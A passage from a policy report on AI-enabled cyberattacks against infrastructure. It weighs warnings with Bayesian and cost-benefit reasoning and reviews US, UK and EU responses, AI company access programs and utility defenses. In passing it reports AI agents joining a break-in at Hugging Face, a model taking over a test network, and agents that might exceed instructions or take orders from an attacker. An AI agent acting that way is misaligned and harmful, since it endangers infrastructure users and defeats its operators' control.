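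Clarke's method can lead to warnings like the one he gave at MIT, that the sea might rise 6 to 9 meters by 2050 or 2075. That is at least twice what he described as the consensus estimate for 2100. Even to rise 6 meters by 2075, the sea would have to rise about 10 centimeters a year, more than 20 times the present rate.

The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided this problem by studying false warnings as well as true ones. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, he examined 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971, taken from a list another researcher drew up in 1977. After decades of further research, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. He then looked for differences between the two groups that people could have noticed at the start.

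He found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from a government official or an advocacy group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference, so the hype Lawson complains about is not evidence that a warning is false.

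AISI's measurements deserve more trust than a congressman's speech under Mazur's first test, although AISI is itself part of a government. His second test counts against nearly every warning about AI in 2026, because people heard so many at once. Neither test is reliable in a single case. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT failed both, because she wrote as a journalist and other scares were fresh in the public's memory, yet DDT did harm wildlife. Mazur also studied warnings about chemicals, drugs and other technologies. Attackers, unlike those hazards, can choose when to strike and may give up if defenses improve.

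### How far a warning raises the odds

A hypothetical example shows why false warnings matter so much. Suppose a crippling attack on infrastructure has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and officials hear warnings of such an attack in 90 percent of the years with one and 40 percent of the years without one.

In 1,000 years of this kind, there would be 20 years with an attack, and officials would have heard a warning in 18 of them. They would also have heard one in 392 of the 980 quiet years. Only 18 of the 410 years with a warning would therefore bring an attack:

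P(attack, given a warning) = (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4%

The warning more than doubles the chance, but an attack remains very unlikely. Someone who investigated only the 20 years with attacks would find a warning in nearly all of them and might conclude that officials had been foolish to ignore the warnings. Clarke and Eddy's past cases are like those 20 years.

The result depends heavily on how often people give warnings in years without attacks. If they did so in only 5 percent of those years, a warning would raise the chance of an attack from 2 percent to about 27 percent. A warning would not change the chance at all if they did so in 90 percent of those years, as often as in years with attacks.

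Real warnings of a digital Pearl Harbor are closer to that last case. Prominent people have given them repeatedly since Jamie Gorelick's testimony in 1996, and no such attack has happened in those 30 years. Another general warning should therefore hardly change an official's estimate. New evidence should change it more, such as AISI's report that a model took over a well-secured test network on every attempt, which no model could do in 2024. That result raises the chance of break-ins considerably and the chance of a long blackout by less.

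### When preparing is worth the cost

Even a small chance can justify spending money if the possible loss is large. Leaving aside any other benefits, officials should prepare if

chance of attack × loss × share of the loss averted > cost

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program costs $1 billion a year and would avert 20 percent of a $100 billion loss. It would save $20 billion in a year with an attack, so it is worth the cost if the yearly chance of an attack is above 5 percent. If the loss were $200 billion, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent.

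With the 4.4 percent chance from the earlier example, officials should reject the program if they expect the smaller loss and pay for it if they expect the larger one. The warning changes the decision only if they expect the larger loss, because the original 2 percent was below both thresholds. The record does little to help them choose, since 30 years without a crippling attack are compatible with a yearly chance of either 2 or 5 percent.

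For a loss like NotPetya's $10 billion, the largest from any cyberattack so far, the same program would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of such an attack were above 50 percent. The case for large spending therefore depends on the risk of a much worse attack, or of many smaller ones whose losses add up. The loss should also include deaths. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at roughly $13 million in cost-benefit analyses, which would add about $39 billion for an attack that killed as many people as September 11.

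The share of the loss that a program would avert matters as much as the chance of an attack, though officials and their critics argue mostly about the chance. If a program averts 2 percent of the loss instead of 20, the chance of an attack must be ten times as high to justify it. The share is also hard to estimate for AI-enabled attacks because a defense may stop working when models improve. Some measures do last, however. If a single payment of $1 billion averted 20 percent of a $100 billion loss for ten years instead of one, the yearly chance of an attack needed to justify it would fall from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

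The coefficient leaves out most of these quantities. Garber complained that Clarke and Eddy gave no guide to ranking the dangers in their book against one another or against hostile states. They did propose responses of increasing ambition: watching for signs of the danger, hedging, reducing the damage and preventing the disaster. The cheaper responses are worth taking at much lower probabilities of disaster. An office that cost $10 million a year and averted only 1 percent of a $100 billion loss would be worth having if the yearly chance of that loss were above 1 percent. Clarke and Eddy want an office of this type, called the National Warning Office, in the White House. Bayesian Investor doubted that it would accomplish much but considered it cheap enough to try.

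The fourth premise also assumes that waiting has no advantages, but officials who wait may learn which attacks are realistic and which defenses work. In Yudkowsky's view, waiting lacks this benefit because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. But the country would almost certainly survive a first attack on its infrastructure and could then repair the weaknesses the attack exposed. Waiting still makes little sense for defenses that take years to build, such as a stock of spare transformers, or when the first attack might be the worst.

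### The cost of overreacting

The best-known study of overreaction after September 11 is *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart. They estimated that the United States had increased domestic security spending by more than $1 trillion over the decade after the attacks, and asked how many attacks the extra spending would have to prevent to be worth it.

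They used much the same rule as the one above. The increase had reached about $75 billion a year, and they assumed, generously in their view, that it reduced the risk by 45 percent. They set the loss from one attack at $100 million, based on the 2010 Times Square car bomb had it succeeded. On those figures, the increase would be justified only if the country would have faced at least 1,667 such attacks a year without the new measures, more than four a day. Fewer attacks would be enough if each did more damage, but the total loss would still have to be about $167 billion a year.

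Mueller and Stewart did not reject every security measure. In a 2008 study, they estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while air marshals cost about $180 million. Supporters of both measures could cite September 11, and the warning was equally true for each, so officials could not have chosen between them on that basis.

Overreaction can also make people less willing to believe the next warning. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) cites research suggesting that people sometimes treat warnings as harmless after several false alarms. It adds that the public can struggle to tell a false alarm from a near miss. In December 2025, security software stopped the attempt to erase data at a large Polish heating plant. Customers noticed nothing, so some might have called an earlier warning false. Officials can reduce this confusion by publishing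 what nearly happened, as Poland did.

Some researchers think governments worry too much about false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a health or environmental danger that did not exist. They confirmed only four as false alarms, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and in another third the science was unsettled.

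This is good evidence that critics call too many things false alarms. It does not show that false alarms are rare, because Hansen and Tickner counted only cases in which a government had acted. To know how often warnings are wrong, an official would also need to count those that led to no regulation, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Hansen and Tickner also required strong scientific evidence that a danger had never existed before they called a warning a false alarm. Nobody could produce such evidence about an attack that did not happen, since the attackers may have changed their minds or met a better defense.

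They also argue that well-designed precautions can bring benefits even if the danger proves unreal. This point applies more directly to infrastructure. A water utility that keeps its manual controls working can use them after a storm, a faulty update or an ordinary equipment failure. Backups also help a hospital recover from criminal attacks that don't involve AI.

Officials can subtract these benefits from the cost. If the hypothetical $1 billion program also saved $600 million a year in ordinary outages and thefts, its threshold for a $100 billion loss would fall from 5 percent to 2 percent. If it saved $1 billion, officials should pay for it even if they thought an AI-enabled catastrophe was impossible.

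Some measures do harm even in years without an attack. A rule that kept the strongest AI models from everyone would also keep them from defenders looking for flaws in their own software. Justifying such a rule would therefore take a higher chance of attack, or better evidence that it would stop attackers, than justifying a request that utilities change their passwords.

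## What governments and AI companies have done in response

In 2025 and 2026, officials and companies responded to warnings about AI-enabled attacks by publishing reviews, holding exercises, restricting some AI models and promising help to utilities. These measures can be judged against the four steps for guarding against surprise: imagining an attack, identifying its signs, collecting information about those signs, and preparing defenses. Americans have done the most on the first step, which also requires the fewest resources.

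### Reviews and exercises

The House Intelligence Committee ended its August 2026 review with 20 recommendations. One concerns "Black Swan" risks from AI, meaning disasters so unusual that few people expect them. The committee wrote that policymakers "must carefully consider" how to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from using AI tools, but it did not assign the job to an agency, set a deadline or propose a budget. It was more specific about the intelligence agencies' own technology, asking Congress for more money for organizations such as In-Q-Tel, an investment fund the CIA helped create. The money would buy tools for the agencies rather than protection for water utilities. The committee also wants the agencies to share more threat information with companies in sectors such as water and energy.

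On September 11, the House Committee on Homeland Security published a 103-page report on how threats had changed in 25 years. The committee wrote that AI had made complex attacks easier for "unsophisticated threat actors," according to *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks* (Billy House, Newsday, 2026). Its chairman, the New York Republican Andrew Garbarino, had seen some of this himself when Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee, as he describes in *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, responded to the report by pointing to the administration's cuts at CISA, the civilian cyberdefense agency.

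Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the public and political revolt that would follow an AI catastrophe, which they expected to be a cyberattack. Such planning might help a company face Congress, but it would not prepare a hospital to treat patients without its computers. Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) comments that no amount of preparation will save these companies from being broken up once Americans associate AI with collapsing infrastructure.

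### White House policy

The White House wants infrastructure companies to defend themselves with AI but has mostly avoided requiring it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that the government was working with industry to get AI models into every sector as quickly as possible. He said the arrival of Mythos in the spring had "crystallized" the administration's work. Starks (2026) reports in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have favored voluntary measures over regulation.

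This policy serves the fourth step, but it also creates a new weakness. Cairncross himself told chief executives to find out which AI agents were running in their systems and what those agents could access. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can change a power plant's settings and might fail, exceed its instructions or take orders from an attacker. An AI that only reads a plant's data and warns the staff is much less dangerous than one that can act on the equipment.

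Outsiders cannot judge the parts of the policy that are hidden from them. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were developing safety measures in secret, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc." Officials have good reasons to hide some defenses from attackers, but a utility cannot prepare for a measure it has not heard of, and Congress cannot check whether the measure works.

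### Signs and information

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes findings on what AI models can do, and utilities learn what hackers are preparing from alerts such as the August one about Siemens controllers. Both help with the second step. But none of these measures specifies how to respond to a given sign, for example by requiring utilities to disconnect certain equipment once AI models can reliably take over its controls.

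The channels for sharing information about attacks have weakened. A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they tell the government or one another about attacks. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025, and its latest temporary extension ends on December 11, 2026. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that both parties and industry want a long renewal, but that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has been the main obstacle. The administration also abolished CIPAC, a council where companies and officials could discuss weaknesses privately, and its replacement was not yet running in November.

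CSIS notes that some of the industry centers that began under Clinton now charge membership fees because of funding cuts. A small utility that cannot pay may miss a warning that a large one receives, although another federal program still distributes technical details of attacks for free.

In 2022 Congress ordered CISA to write a regulation requiring infrastructure companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The agency was still finalizing it in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The rule should eventually help, but until it takes effect, many owners can keep an attack secret, and officials may not notice if one intruder hits ten utilities in a week.

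### CISA's staff, money and powers

CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, since Trump returned to office. Trump had fired its founding director in 2020 for vouching for that year's election, and Republicans later accused the agency of policing what people said about elections. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget and that Congress cut about $300 million. For 2027 the White House has proposed about $2.49 billion, $386 million (roughly 13 percent) below the 2025 level.

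The administration is also trying to hire staff at CISA. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, promised to fill about 600 jobs there. By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Yet Thompson says the 2027 budget would remove another 900 positions. The plans may conflict less than they seem to, because a budget can cut jobs that are already vacant, but recruits could reasonably worry about job security.

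In late August, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to infrastructure operators, saying the services were redundant. The decision came weeks after the July attacks on water utilities, many of which were using default passwords that an assessor could have told them to change.

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a conference that without serious changes, officials would have to explain to their families "why we didn't do enough." *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency began a yearlong review of its services in October. James Lewis, a researcher who helped design earlier US cyber policy, told McKay that CISA could no longer function.

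Lewis may be right, but nobody has shown publicly that a particular attack succeeded because of the cuts. In August, Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate, acknowledging in their letter that little is known about the effects (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) describes a bill that would make CISA itself work out how many people it needs.

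CISA has limited authority, and more staff would not change that. The agency is supposed to coordinate the response to a major cyberattack, but CSIS points out that it has no clear power to direct other departments and that private companies mostly do not have to cooperate with it. Clarke complained of the same problem in his job. This weakness is partly deliberate. Jen Easterly, as director, often said that CISA did not want to become a regulator, and companies may speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them.

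### Restricted models and early access

AI companies have helped most with the fourth step, by giving defenders their strongest hacking models first. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government to find and repair flaws in their own software. In June, OpenAI improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only approved users can access, and started a project to fix open-source software, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*.

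This approach works only while attackers lack an equally good model, and downloadable models have recently caught up within months. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and relied on built-in safeguards to stop customers from using it for attacks. Protection now depends largely on how hard those safeguards are to evade.

Early access also helps some defenders much more than others. A browser maker can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to most users within days. A water utility did not write the software in its pumps, so it has to wait for the manufacturer's fix and then find a time to install it. Anthropic's $100 million is in credits for using an AI model, which can't pay the wages of someone who knows how to use one. Divided evenly among the country's 50,000 or so community water systems, the credits would come to $2,000 each.

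Rushed repairs can also cause harm. In *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, Lichtenberg (2026) blames flawed repairs for November's outages at banks and airlines.

### The open letter and the conflict of interest

The August letter about a "limited window" is the companies' fullest statement of what they want others to do. Its text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, contains requests for four groups:

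- Every organization should treat security as urgently as an incident already under way, and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first.
- Security companies should help infrastructure operators install defensive AI and check that repairs work.
- Governments should pay for defense at essential services that lack staff or money, and give more defenders access to capable AI.
- AI companies should provide funding, training and access to their models, and make AI agents traceable.

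The letter contains no deadlines, binding commitments or sums of money, as TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes.

Critics object that many of the signatories sell the AI tools and security services that governments would buy if they followed the letter's advice. Lawson makes a similar complaint about the "day after" exercises, comparing them to corporate research that doubles as advertising. OpenAI faces a further objection because it published the letter one day after its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face. An outside assessment found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the break-in. According to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*, the company is perhaps the one most directly responsible for the new danger.

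The companies' defenders can reply that people with nothing to sell agree with much of the warning. AISI, for example, took its own measurements of the rapid improvement in AI's hacking skills. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports that the signatories also include banks, which would have to buy the new defenses, and insurers, which might have to pay for the damage. Some of the letter's advice is not about AI, since it lists weak passwords and other weak login controls, excessive permissions and missing updates among the main problems.

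The reply is convincing about the danger but less so about the remedy. The signatories ask AI companies to supply more tools and money, but do not ask them to delay a model that is too dangerous to release. That request would burden the leading signatories the most. Cilluffo and Sellers, who work at a university institute, say the country cannot rely on voluntary restraint. They would put independent evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit or suspend development when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. They would also require companies to report serious incidents quickly to the government and to anyone affected, which OpenAI failed to do after the Medicare breach in Australia.

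### What operators can do against any attacker

Water and power companies can start by separating the control network from the office network and the internet. A criminal who steals an office password then cannot use it to change the chlorine dose. Some plants use a device that physically lets data travel only outward, so managers can see the readings but nobody outside can send a command. Separation tends to weaken as suppliers add connections for remote maintenance and staff forget about them, so someone has to keep checking.

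Manual operation limits the damage if an intruder gets past a system's defenses. Workers need to know which valves to turn, have gauges they can read on site, and practice with the computers switched off. A small waterworks can run this way for days if it has enough people. A large power grid is much harder to run by hand because operators must balance supply and demand every second.

Old equipment takes longer to secure because manufacturers no longer update many controllers. Cairncross wants incentives to replace these systems, a task he admits is not "sexy." Until a utility can afford new equipment, it can put a protected gateway in front of the old controller so that only approved computers can reach it.

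Finally, operators can rehearse recovery by keeping copies of each controller's program where an intruder cannot erase them and practicing restoring a system from those copies before an emergency. A utility that has never tried this may find that a copy is incomplete or that the only person who understands it has retired. Cilluffo and Sellers also propose testing whether a service can continue after its owners disconnect a failed or compromised AI.

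### Why small utilities lag

Customers pay for most of this through their bills, and small utilities have few customers. Suppose a new gateway costs $50,000 to buy and install. A town with 500 water customers would need to charge each of them $100, while a city with 500,000 could cover the same cost by charging each 10 cents. The city would need more equipment, but far less than a thousand times as much.

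Small utilities also lack staff. Lewis told McKay about meeting a state association of water utilities, many of which had about 12 employees and where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time." Free software or a better AI model does little for a utility if nobody there has time to install it. Town councils that set water rates may also prefer to spend money on replacing a leaking main rather than on security, since residents notice leaks but not failed attacks.

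Federal help has been small and irregular. The main grant program for state and local cybersecurity began with $1 billion over four years, shared among all the states, to cover schools, police and city halls as well as utilities. The House voted to renew it in November 2025, but a year later Thompson still listed an extension among his plans for the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

Small power companies face many of the same limits. Federal security standards are mandatory for the large power plants and transmission lines on the main grid, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day. The standards mostly do not cover the local lines that carry electricity to homes, and many cooperatives and town-owned companies run these lines. Water systems have no comparable federal standard. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected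 water systems, but it withdrew the instruction after three states and two water associations challenged it in court. The challengers argued in part that small systems could not bear the cost.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has relied more on legal duties. Since 2018 it has required large suppliers of energy, water, transport and health care to manage the risks to their computer systems, and can fine them up to £17 million if they don't. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend such duties to data centers and companies that run other organizations' computers. As introduced, the bill would require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours, raise the maximum fine for large companies to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, and let ministers order a company to act against a threat to national security.

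Britain can regulate water more easily than the United States can because a few large companies supply most of its customers and can spread the cost over millions of bills. But legal duties do not remove the danger, as the NCSC's forecast of AI-powered ransomware shows.

The European Union requires energy and water suppliers to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Its rules generally exempt organizations with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, so a small water utility may have no more legal duties there than in the United States.

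### The pattern of 1998 to 2001

Under Clinton and in Bush's first months in office, the government readily made plans and coordinated efforts, but it imposed few requirements on private infrastructure owners and gave its warning center too few analysts. The situation in 2026 is similar in some ways and worse in others.

| | 1998 to 2001 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | A national plan of 159 pages | Two House reviews and a new CISA strategy |
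| Coordination | New offices and industry centers | More work with AI companies, but CIPAC abolished and the sharing law renewed only temporarily |
| Federal money | Infrastructure protection doubled, but the warning center was short of analysts | CISA's budget cut, with further cuts proposed |
| Duties on private owners | Almost none | Rules for the main grid and pipelines, none comparable for water |
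| Attitude of companies | Many thought the danger remote | More than 100 asked for urgent action |

Coordination is harder than it was in Clarke's time, when his colleagues were opening new channels between government and industry. Today's officials are still replacing a channel that the administration closed. Spending on infrastructure protection rose before 2001, whereas CISA's budget has been falling even as officials say the danger is rising. This comparison is less exact, because CISA accounts for only part of federal spending on cybersecurity.

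Governments have imposed some binding requirements since Clarke advised against regulation, usually after something went wrong. The main grid got enforceable standards after the accidental blackout of 2003, and pipeline companies got them after the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021. The attacks of July 2026 may lead to similar standards for water utilities, although most of the damage was minor and the 2023 lawsuit showed that some states and suppliers would resist strongly.
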